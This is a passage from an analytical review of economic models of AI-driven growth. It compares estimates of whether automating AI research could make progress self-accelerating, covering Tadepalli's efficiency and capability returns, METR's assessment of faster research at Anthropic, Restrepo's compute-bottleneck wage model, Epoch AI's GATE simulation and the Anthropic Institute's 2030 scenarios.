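The headline figure of 13% thus depends almost entirely on the returns to chip research, and would roughly double if these were the same as the returns to software research. But AI companies are automating software research first, and on that path the returns to software research determine whether anything else has to be automated.

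That value may be too high for another reason. Software researchers need compute for experiments, and in the past both the number of researchers and the amount of compute grew. Crediting all the progress to the researchers overstates how much adding researchers alone would achieve. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that allowing for this cuts the returns to about a third, which puts them below 1.

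Reliance on experimental compute weakens the feedback loop less in the wider model, because a growing economy can also buy more chips for experiments. Suppose software's overall r is 1, but two thirds of its progress depends on experimental compute and one third on researchers. Automating all software research then contributes only 0.33 to the loop on its own. But each doubling of hardware still eventually produces 1.5 doublings of software, and growth becomes explosive if machines do a little over 6% of the work in the other sectors. The 5% in the six-year simulation would be slightly too low.

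The figure for general research is also poorly supported. For the economy as a whole, *Estimating Idea Production* finds very little statistical evidence that the usual measure of research effort affects productivity. This matters less here, because general research accounts for only 7% of the test figure when automation is equal everywhere.

Better data would have to come largely from AI companies. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that randomly assign compute budgets to researchers to measure how much their progress depends on compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask companies to publish how fast their software is getting more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

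Cunningham and colleagues, who include Halperin, build on the same kind of feedback model to roughly estimate how strong the loop is now. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% a point since coding agents appeared, based on how much faster engineers say they work. By this estimate the loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration, though it has recently been getting stronger. Such self-reports are weak evidence, and the authors describe both the data and the model as very uncertain.

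Capping AI at human quality would probably lower software's r further. Researchers usually measure software progress by how much computation it takes to train a system to a given standard. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. In Davidson and colleagues' model, however, the machine workers have to become cheaper to run, and cheaper training helps with that only indirectly. Much of the value of cheaper training so far has been that companies could train more capable systems for the same money, and that part of the gain would be lost if AI could not get past human level. With software's r at 0.5 instead of 1, the threshold for equal automation would rise only to 14%, but an economy that had automated all its software research would still need to automate about 8% of everything else.

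## More copies or better systems: two 2026 models of AI research

Davidson and colleagues count every improvement in AI software as extra machine workers. But better software can also let AI do research tasks it couldn't do before, and a thousand copies of a system may not help with a task that none of them can do. A human-level ceiling might therefore matter more in AI research than in most other work.

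*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress in efficiency and progress in capability separately. Efficiency is the amount of research work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do, the automation share f. If new software halves the compute needed to write and debug an experiment, efficiency doubles, and a company can run twice as many machine researchers on the same chips. If AI becomes able to decide which experiment to run, f rises.

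This model holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed, so it shows when software progress would keep speeding up without hiring, new factories or a growing economy.

### Why it takes both

Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and M machine researchers, each of whom does as much work as a person. If σ between research tasks is 0.5, the company's research output, measured in human researchers, is

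research output = 1 / (f²/M + (1 − f)²/1,000)

When there are too few machines to cover their share of the tasks, people help with those tasks too, and output is simply M + 1,000. (The numbers are illustrative, and Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61.)

| Machine researchers | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,600 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
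| 1 million | 4,000 | 93,000 | 926,000 |
| No limit | 4,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |

If AI can do half of the tasks, the first 1,000 machine researchers double the company's output, but the next 999,000 only double it again, because people still have to do the other half. If there are only 1,000 machine researchers, raising the share of tasks AI can do (f) from 50% to 99% adds nothing, because the same machines have more tasks to cover.

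Output thus has two limits. One is the total number of researchers, and the other is the bottom row of the table, which is L/(1 − f)^(1/(1 − σ)) for L people. Progress keeps speeding up only if each doubling of all the research done so far more than doubles both limits. That gives two conditions:

- Efficiency has to more than double, because the company cannot add chips.
- The share of tasks left to people has to fall by a factor of more than 2^(1 − σ). At a σ of 0.61, this is a fall of 24%.

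Tadepalli calls the number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of research the efficiency returns, and the number of doublings of the second limit the capability returns. Both have to be above 1, and in the long run the lower one sets the pace. If it is 1.07, each doubling of research speeds up software progress by only 5%. If it is 2, the speed doubles. (The same factor of 1 − σ sets the required speed of automation in Davidson and colleagues' economy-wide model.)

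When both conditions hold, software quality in the equations also becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this can happen only if the time taken by each trip around the feedback loop shrinks toward zero. If building and testing a new system always took at least three months, progress could still be faster than exponential, but software quality would remain finite on every date.

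### The estimates

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Since late 2022, staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year and efficiency about 2.5-fold. The ratio of the growth rates is 1.07, which is barely enough.

The 2.5 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight is on an estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who used the prices of open-weight models to estimate how fast the compute needed for a fixed score on a science test has fallen. After removing hardware improvements, they found that it fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. The other three estimates come from the cost of training, and one of them is only 9% a year because it excludes improvements that work only at large scale. Leaving that one out would raise the efficiency returns to 1.24. Counting the growth of experimental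 compute as part of research effort would lower them to 0.80.

Zhu's price data also suggest a lower figure. Prices that halve every eleven months imply efficiency returns of 0.88, and part of that price decline comes from better hardware. The cost of a completed task has stayed flat, which would put the returns at zero or below, although prices also reflect profit margins and the difficulty of the tasks customers request.

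Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli estimates its growth indirectly:

1. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that AI completes half the time. It defines length as the time a skilled person needs. Since 2023 this length has doubled every 131 days.
2. Whitfill and colleagues attribute 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, which the model holds fixed.
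3. METR has timed people on 96 of its test tasks. In this sample, each doubling of the length that AI can handle removes about 60% of the work hours still left to people.
4. Software progress alone would therefore let AI take over about 69% of the remaining research work each year. Adjusted for σ and for the growth of research effort, this gives capability returns of 3.45.

The 69% is far higher than the 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti measured for machines in private business, partly because research on software happens almost entirely on computers. But METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. By mid-2026 AI could already complete 12-hour software tasks half the time, so the estimate increasingly depends on an assumption about how much research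 consists of even longer tasks.

Basing the pattern on tasks longer than one hour, instead of those longer than four, lowers the capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero has almost the same effect, and the two changes together lower the returns to about 0.5. To account for such uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from plausible ranges.

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of draws above 1 |
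|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws, which is a more robust result. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress keeps speeding up, more than knowing everything else combined.

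### AI that stops at human level

Limiting AI to human-level ability need not stop either kind of progress. Since f covers only tasks that people can do, human-level AI could eventually do all of them. Efficiency could also keep growing, because AI could do the same work with fewer and fewer resources.

The model counts better work as a gain in efficiency, so an AI that does a task twice as well is equivalent to one that does it at the same quality for half the cost. A ceiling would rule out gains in quality beyond human level, but the estimate of 1.07 includes few of them, since it comes mostly from the falling cost of reaching a fixed standard. Tadepalli's calculation therefore applies almost unchanged to an economy with a ceiling.

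It probably understates what could happen in an economy without one. Ord calls the growth in models of this kind a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Tadepalli likewise leaves out an explosion driven by AI that chooses research directions better than any person.

Once AI can do every research task, only the efficiency condition matters, and it holds in 56% of draws. Tadepalli's equations always leave some tasks to people, however, so full automation would need a different model. A ceiling on capability might even push companies toward efficiency. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that companies can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold if they use ten to a hundred times as much compute to train it. A company that could not build a more capable system would have more reason to do this, though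 on fixed hardware the gain would soon run out.

### Which researchers to copy

Tadepalli developed the model because of an objection to simply counting researchers. The standard equation for ideas implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same argument applies to copies of a mediocre AI system.

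The objection is stronger if AI can only match a competent person than if it can match the best one. Suppose competent machines can do 90% of research tasks, but only 50 of the company's 1,000 researchers can do the rest. With σ at 0.5, even unlimited machine researchers would raise output only about fivefold. If AI could match the best person at each task, this limit would disappear, even though no system would be better than every human at any task.

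Choosing what to work on is the usual example of a task that only a few people do well. AI may already be competitive at it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. But Anthropic was testing its own model, and single decisions are easier to score than a research program that takes years to produce results.

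Cunningham and colleagues also roughly calculate how many extra copies of a system would match a gain in quality. They measure quality on the Epoch Capabilities Index and combine two older studies to estimate that one extra point is equivalent to running about 16% to 35% more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Making up that difference with copies of 3.7 Sonnet would take between 11 and about 120 times as many. If the world's AI compute keeps doubling every seven months, it will take two to four years to grow by that much. This calculation assumes that enough copies can always make up for lower quality, which Tadepalli disputes for research as a whole. The assumption is more plausible for a task that both systems can do.

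Copies may also duplicate each other's work. Economists allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power λ, which is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the speed of progress. Tadepalli's estimated returns already include such losses, but the data come from years when companies were hiring people with different training and hunches. A million copies of one system might all have the same idea at the same time. The efficiency returns are proportional to λ, so they would fall to 1 if λ were only about 6% lower for copies than for human researchers.

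Developers could reduce the overlap by assigning each copy a different problem or by training several different systems. They could also use some of the compute to run fewer copies at a higher speed, since one copy thinking ten times as fast would not repeat work that ten separate copies might each do.

### The loop as a product

Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler description of the loop, in which better AI makes research more productive, research improves the algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable. They measure each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop, and progress keeps accelerating on its own if the result is greater than 1.

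Their threshold of 15% comes from following a small improvement around the loop:

1. Research increases by 1%. Algorithms and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the algorithms also become about 1% more efficient.
2. More efficient algorithms have the same effect as more training compute. A tenfold increase raises the index by about 15 points, so a 1% increase raises it by 0.065.
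3. To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points have to make research at least 1% more productive, which is about 15% per point.

The observed figure of 9% per point assumes that productivity rose fourfold over the 16 points between the two Claude models. Anthropic engineers reported that gain in a survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would give 4% per point, while reaching 15% would have taken a gain of about twelvefold. However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase in the gain per point.

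A hard ceiling on capability would break the last link in this loop, because better algorithms would no longer make AI more capable. The product of the elasticities would then fall to zero. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithms could still improve at an accelerating rate while capability stood still. In an appendix, they add a loop that could drive this: more efficient inference (running a trained system) allows more machine researchers, who find ways to make inference more efficient still. If capability is frozen, that loop has to sustain itself alone, which is essentially Tadepalli's efficiency condition.

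An experiment by Cunningham and other METR researchers suggests that it is weak at present. They had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of a small language model, which human volunteers also compete to do. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while people kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. If people can continue where the agents get stuck, the agents are not yet at human level on this problem, so the result is better evidence about copies of 2026 systems than about copies of a system that could do everything a researcher does.

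Faster AI research would also not necessarily make the economy grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimizing code against a clear score, from the broad ones that most jobs require, and they think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. Some narrow gains run out quickly. If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast.

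### Experiments and the supply of chips

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and other work outside the final training runs of its products.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers can replace experimental compute (σ), using changes in the relative cost of researchers and compute. Tadepalli reports that their estimate of σ is 2.58 if the input is all research compute. If the input is instead the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, the estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

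Suppose researchers and compute start out equally important, and a company gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips. Its research output rises about 35-fold if σ is 2.58, but not at all if σ is zero. Which result applies depends on whether researchers can test ideas on small models and trust that the results carry over to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Like Ho and Whitfill, they want companies to run randomized experiments, or at least to ask managers what they would achieve with twice as many researchers or twice as much compute.

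If experiments are the bottleneck, limiting AI to human level slows progress more. Extra copies need more chips to run their tests, while a better researcher would learn more from each test or know which ones to skip. An economy limited to human-level AI couldn't save compute this way and would have to wait for more hardware.

### The doubled pace at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published the most direct evidence so far on how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers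 included, the ratio is 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

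A doubled pace does not by itself mean that the loop can sustain its own acceleration. Both models define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration with a fixed number of people and chips, and Anthropic is a growing company. Even with returns below 1, a sudden increase in research effort speeds up progress for a while. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is also too wide to detect a loop as weak as Tadepalli's central estimate, in which each doubling of research adds 5% to the speed. Finally, the index measures how capable AI is, while the largest uncertainty in Tadepalli's model is how fast AI gets cheaper to run.

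The result does imply a very large increase in the work that researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates it as follows:

1. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, their progress has to speed up by a factor of two to three to double the overall pace.
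2. Progress in algorithms depends on both researchers and experiments. If these matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers have to get four to nine times as much done.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the factor has to be higher, perhaps ten.

Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about twelve. Under Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a rise from four to twelve would pass the 15% threshold if the index gained fewer than about seven points over the same period. If only half of research depends on researchers, as Cotra assumes, that limit falls to three or four points. Both factors are self-reported, so this does not show that the threshold has been passed.

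METR's finding also bears on Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If research labor could not replace experiments at all (σ = 0), adding more of it could not have doubled the pace. So if AI caused most of the acceleration, σ is probably above zero, unless AI mainly made experiments cheaper.

Cotra compares a tenfold gain to giving every researcher ten days of work time for each day that passes, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people. A human-level system could provide part of that gain by working faster. But Anthropic's models were not limited to human level, and they became more capable over the same period that companies began to run far more of them. OpenAI, for example, reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding rose a hundredfold in six months. METR's headline figure combines the gain from better systems with the gain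 from more and faster copies, and a company whose AI stopped at human level could get only the second kind of gain.

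## Computing power as the scarce input: Restrepo's model and GATE

Extra copies of an AI system need chips to run on. An economy with human-level AI can therefore add machine workers only as fast as it adds compute or learns to use less of it per worker. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what happens to growth and wages when compute becomes the main scarce input. (Restrepo also sits on an advisory council of Anthropic.)

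Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point at which every kind of economically valuable work can be done with a finite amount of compute. If a person can do a tax return in an hour, some number of chips must be able to do it too, though the number could be so large that nobody would ever use them. The definition also covers physical work, for which Restrepo counts the energy that machines need along with the compute. Restrepo also assumes that the stock of compute grows without limit, at a pace that nothing else in the economy affects.

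### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, without which growth stalls, and supplementary work, which is useful but doesn't have to increase for the economy to keep growing. His suggested examples of bottleneck work include food and energy production, logistics, science and national defense. His examples of supplementary work are crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

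Formally, work is a bottleneck if, as output grows without limit, either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it must also grow without limit. If both can stay within bounds, the work is supplementary.

The part about value makes bottlenecks a wider category than weak links. Take two tasks with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 2, so that output is (√X + √Z)². If X stays at 1 while Z rises from 1 to 10,000, output rises from 4 to 10,201, so X hardly holds the economy back. But the value of one more unit of X rises from 2 to 101 and would keep rising with Z, so X is a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the paper, the economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss a simpler reading in which only tasks with σ at 1 or below are bottlenecks. That reading is closer to the everyday meaning of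 the word but does not match the written definition.

### From bottlenecks to wages

The first result is that machines eventually do all bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. If some of this work were left to people alone, its value would keep rising as the rest of the economy grew. That value would eventually exceed the cost of the compute needed to do the same work, and firms would start using machines. Some supplementary work may always be left to people, because its value never exceeds the cost of the compute needed to do it.

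Once machines do some of every bottleneck task, a worker's contribution is the compute that the worker saves. People and compute, which used to multiply each other's output, now simply add up:

output = output per chip × (number of chips + chips needed to replace all the workers)

This formula applies when all work is a bottleneck. Supplementary work adds a term that does not grow with compute. An example with made-up numbers shows how the other results follow from the formula. In the example, an economy has a million workers, replacing each worker would take 10 chips, and each chip produces $5,000 a year.

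| Chips | Output per year | Yearly wage | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $55 billion | $50,000 | 91% |
| 10 million | $100 billion | $50,000 | 50% |
| 100 million | $550 billion | $50,000 | 9% |
| 1 billion | $5,050 billion | $50,000 | 1% |

Output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. The wage stays at $50,000, the value of what 10 chips produce, because no firm would pay more for a person than for the chips that could do the same job. A worker whose job would take 20 chips earns $100,000. Because wages stay fixed while output grows, labor's share of income falls toward zero. People in supplementary jobs that firms don't automate earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise firms would replace them.

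Nobody knows how many chips it would take to do one worker's job. Restrepo uses estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain, and an H100 chip performs about 10^15, so matching a brain would take roughly 1 to 1,000 chips. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour per chip, the ceiling on wages would be between $2.74 and $2,740 an hour.

In Hanson's model wages keep falling along with computer prices, whereas in Restrepo's model they settle at a fixed level. This is because production in Hanson's model also requires buildings and other capital, which grow more slowly than the number of computers, so each additional computer adds less output. Restrepo's economy uses only compute and people, so each additional unit of compute adds the same amount of output.

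### Could wages fall below today's?

Restrepo also argues that AGI cannot make workers as a group poorer than they were before compute automated any work, though individual workers could still lose. Suppose a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI. Their output there would equal what they earned before automation. If that were more than their current wages, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses everyone efficiently.

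But the zone would need land, materials and tools. The essay *Wages under superintelligence* argues that if AI gets more out of each unit of capital than people do, people might be unable to afford any capital and would then earn only what they can make with their bare hands. Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages fails if other resources are scarce, but he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy too. Even if it doesn't, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources could not fall, though this helps only people who own some of those resources. Benzell estimated a roughly 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today.

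### Fast growth needs fast-growing compute

In Restrepo's model, if compute grows by 3% a year, so does output, however capable the machines are. By Restrepo's round figures, the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year, and has grown another thousandfold since then, or nearly 50% a year. Output growth would be just under the 30% threshold if compute grew at the earlier rate, and well above it at the later one.

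When Restrepo also lets machines do research, output grows 1 + r times as fast as compute, where r is the returns to research. With r at 0.32, compute growth of 23% a year is enough for output growth of 30%.

Restrepo concludes that even this version leads to no singularity, but that follows from fixing the growth of compute in advance. If people could spend extra output on more chips, as in Davidson's 2021 report, an economy in which machines did all the work and research would grow ever faster at any r above zero. Restrepo's result is therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

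Output also lags behind compute at first. In the table, doubling the number of chips from 1 million raises output by only 9%, while doubling it from 1 billion raises it by 99%. By the earlier estimate, which uses the lowest figure for a brain's computing power, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 had the computing power of about 10 million brains. The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so if capacity kept doubling every ten months, chips would match the whole workforce after about seven years, or 15 years if replacing a person took a thousand times as much compute. Both figures assume that AI could already do every job.

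Restrepo assumes that machines will eventually be able to do every task but gives no dates, so the model addresses the weak-link objection only in the long run. Until machines can do the last bottleneck task, a few human tasks can hold back the economy, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, where the last task can take two centuries to automate.

Restrepo describes two ways of getting there. If compute is scarce, firms first automate the work that needs the least compute, and wages adjust smoothly. If software is the constraint, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and wages can drop suddenly. Automating some of a group's tasks can also raise its wages, but they are certain to drop when AI becomes able to do the group's last remaining task, because its workers had been earning extra for a scarce skill.

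Fradkin doubts that we can learn much about the next hundred years from results about the infinite future. Benzell thinks it more than 90% likely that labor's share will fall a long way within a century of AGI, perhaps from 60% to between 5% and 20%, but less than 10% likely that it will fall below 1%.

### What the discussants would change

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their published comments on the paper, argue that the definition of AGI is stricter than the growth result requires. No amount of compute could replace athletes, because people watch sports for human struggle and achievement. But output could still grow without limit if machines could do some set of tasks sufficient for growth, and they propose defining AGI as the ability to do such a set. This definition makes the result easier to believe, though someone still has to show that the remaining human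 tasks are inessential.

Their objection to the production function is more serious. Restrepo assumes that doubling people and compute doubles output, which leaves out rare earths and other materials that more work cannot readily supply. How much this matters depends on how easily other inputs can replace those materials, measured by the elasticity of substitution (σ). If σ were 1 and materials took a constant 10% of income, compute growth of 30% would still give output growth of 27%. If σ were below 1, growth would eventually stop. The same function represents what people want. As people get richer, they spend more of their income on things like healthcare, education and entertainment, and they may want fulfilling work, which full automation would take away.

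Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will keep growing as it has. Ordinary processors' performance per dollar improved 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Graphics chips, which run most AI, have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. If chips and algorithms both stopped improving, each doubling of compute would cost twice as much as the last. Compute could then grow faster than output only while people spent a rising share of output on it.

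In that case, machine workers might also stay too expensive for many jobs, and the economy could settle at a fixed amount of compute. Thompson and colleagues cite 2024 research on computer vision, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades at some tasks machines can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Roodman estimates that prices have fallen much faster than that since 2023, by a factor of 13 a year. Thompson and colleagues urge economists to model where compute comes from instead of taking its growth as given.

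### GATE: letting the economy buy its compute

Ege Erdil and others at Epoch AI had already built a model of this kind. *GATE*, an interactive simulation from March 2025, joins three parts into a loop:

1. **Compute.** The economy spends output on chips, on better chip designs and on better software. Better software improves every existing chip, while better designs improve only new ones. Costs rise steeply if the economy tries to add chips quickly, and 30% of chips wear out every year.
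2. **Automation.** Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of tasks. The rest of the compute runs machine workers on the tasks that AI can already do.
3. **Production.** People, machine workers and ordinary capital produce output, some of which buys more compute.

By default, AI can do about 10% of tasks at the start and all of them once a training run reaches about 10^36.5 operations, about 60 billion times the largest run at the start of 2025. Above about 10^30.5 operations, each tenfold increase in training compute adds roughly 15 percentage points to the automation share f. AI can also do somewhat harder tasks if it uses more compute while working, but it then costs more to run.

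An imaginary planner sets investment to make people as well off as possible over time. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the default simulation can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do about 50% to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected the remaining human tasks to slow growth more.

The tasks are complements, with σ at 0.61, so human tasks limit output. The next table shows that limit, calculated from the model's formula, for an economy that starts with 10% of its tasks automated. The calculation assumes almost unlimited machine labor on the automated tasks and enough investment for ordinary capital to keep up.

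| Share of tasks automated | Largest rise in output if workers move to the remaining tasks | If they cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 50% | 4.4-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 70% | 16-fold | 5.4-fold |
| 90% | 264-fold | 29-fold |

Going from 10% to 50% automation in five years could raise output by about 35% a year, but spreading the same change over fifty years would raise it by only 3% a year. Growth in *GATE* is so fast mainly because of rapid automation, which results from the planner's enormous investments.

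### Settings that slow GATE down

According to Epoch AI, the most important settings are the amount of training needed for full automation, how early AI starts taking over tasks, and the returns to research on chips and software. Plausible values for the amount of training range from 10^33 to 10^41 operations, a factor of 100 million.

Users can also switch on three obstacles. The first reduces the payoff from research, to reflect that companies invest less when others share the benefits. The second makes investors unsure how far automation can go, and the third keeps people from moving to new tasks. With all three on, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and still becomes explosive around full automation.

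The default σ is probably too high. Epoch AI takes it from economy-wide estimates, and Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks must be lower than these. At Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, automating 70% of tasks could raise output at most about fivefold, even if workers moved freely. Potlogea and Ho say that much stricter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration in *GATE*, but the later phases of automation would then matter more.

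The dates in the simulation deserve little trust. By default, world output grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, put the chance at about one in a thousand, because even miners who dig by hand would have to become more productive, or other industries would have to grow faster to make up for them. The forecast also depends on the planner spending $25 trillion on AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output, whereas actual spending on compute was about $200 billion in 2024. Switching on the obstacles to research and the uncertainty lowers the planner's share only to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho say the gap may mean the world is investing too little, but admit that they cannot explain it. It could equally mean that spending produces automation too quickly in the model.

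Epoch AI's team says the results are not forecasts and are more useful for understanding how the model's parts interact than for exact numbers. Some omissions make growth too fast. The model assumes that software can replace people in every task without robots, and it leaves out shortages of training data. In a review of the model, Ryan Greenblatt points out that it also has no separate budget for the compute that researchers use in experiments. The economist Ben Golub calls the assumptions about the costs of expansion and of running AI controversial, but values them because they give people something definite to argue about.

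Another omission, by contrast, lowers the model's predicted growth. AI in *GATE* improves chips and software but no other technology, so the model lacks the research loop that makes growth accelerate in Davidson's work. Including that loop would often make growth accelerate without limit, which the simulation could not handle.

### AI that is no better than people

Neither model requires AI to surpass people. In Restrepo's model, the amount of compute needed for each kind of work falls to a fixed level and stays there, and all later growth comes from more compute or from ordinary research. Restrepo defines superintelligence separately and does not rely on it.

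Restrepo does appeal to higher quality in one argument, though. Some patients might insist on a human therapist, but he replies that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch, for example with a system that is always available, never gets tired and works like a superhuman team of experts. If AI stopped at human level, the system could still be available and tireless, but it would lack the superhuman skill. Some of this work might then need a human however much compute was available. Growth could continue if the work was supplementary, but if it was a bottleneck, the weak-link objection would apply even in the long run.

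In *GATE*, AI can at most do all the tasks that people do now, and machine labor is measured by the number of people needed to do the same work. After full automation, the planner stops training new systems because better AI has no use in the model. The explosive growth in the simulation therefore comes from adding machine workers that are no more capable than people. Growth tends to level off after full automation, as is common in models where AI adds workers but does not speed up general research. Epoch AI warns that the model's predictions are poor from around full automation onward, and notes that real systems might go on to do valuable tasks that no person can.

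## Automating office work only: the Anthropic Institute scenarios and their critics

In *GATE*, software can take over every job, including jobs that would need a robot. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, instead assume that until 2030 AI does only cognitive work and humans keep doing the physical work. In the most extreme of their three scenarios, US growth still reaches 15% a year.

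The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. Anton Korinek also worked on the four-sector model of AI research, and Charles Jones on the model of weak links. Anthropic has an obvious interest in what people expect from AI. But the paper doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios, and readers can enter their own numbers in an online version of the model.

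### From office tasks to output

The model divides workers into two groups. About 62% work in cognitive occupations such as management, teaching, law, sales and office work. The rest do jobs such as building, cleaning and driving, which the model assumes AI does not automate.

Suppose AI can do 30% of all tasks, weighted by what they cost in wages. People use it for 40% of that work, so AI performs 12% of all tasks. Each use lowers the cost of the task by 36%, which is 0.45 in logarithms. Labor receives 60% of income, so the whole economy becomes more productive by roughly

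0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%

These figures are from the middle scenario, and the exact solution is 2.9%. Only the product of the first two percentages affects the result. AI that can do half of all tasks, but that people use for only a fifth of those, has the same effect as AI that can do a tenth of all tasks and that people always use for them.

Output in this scenario rises by 8.3%, much more than productivity, because firms also acquire more capital. A company that replaces a bookkeeper with AI has to buy or rent computers to run it, and the bookkeeper's next job needs equipment too. The capital stock ends up 14% larger than it would be without AI.

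The model sets σ at 0.5 both between different tasks and between two pieces of work of the same kind. A contract review by AI is therefore as hard to substitute for one by a lawyer as legal work is for plumbing. This strict assumption probably makes growth too slow, since a client who needs a contract checked may not care who does it.

### Three paths to 2030

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
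|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work that AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |
| Growth in the year to January 2030 (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor's share of income (60% without AI) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

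In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. It more than doubles productivity on the tasks it affects, it replaces the worker in nine cases out of ten, and no new office tasks replace the lost ones. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. When they ran the answers through the model, the median result was output 8.6% higher than it would be without AI, close to the middle scenario.

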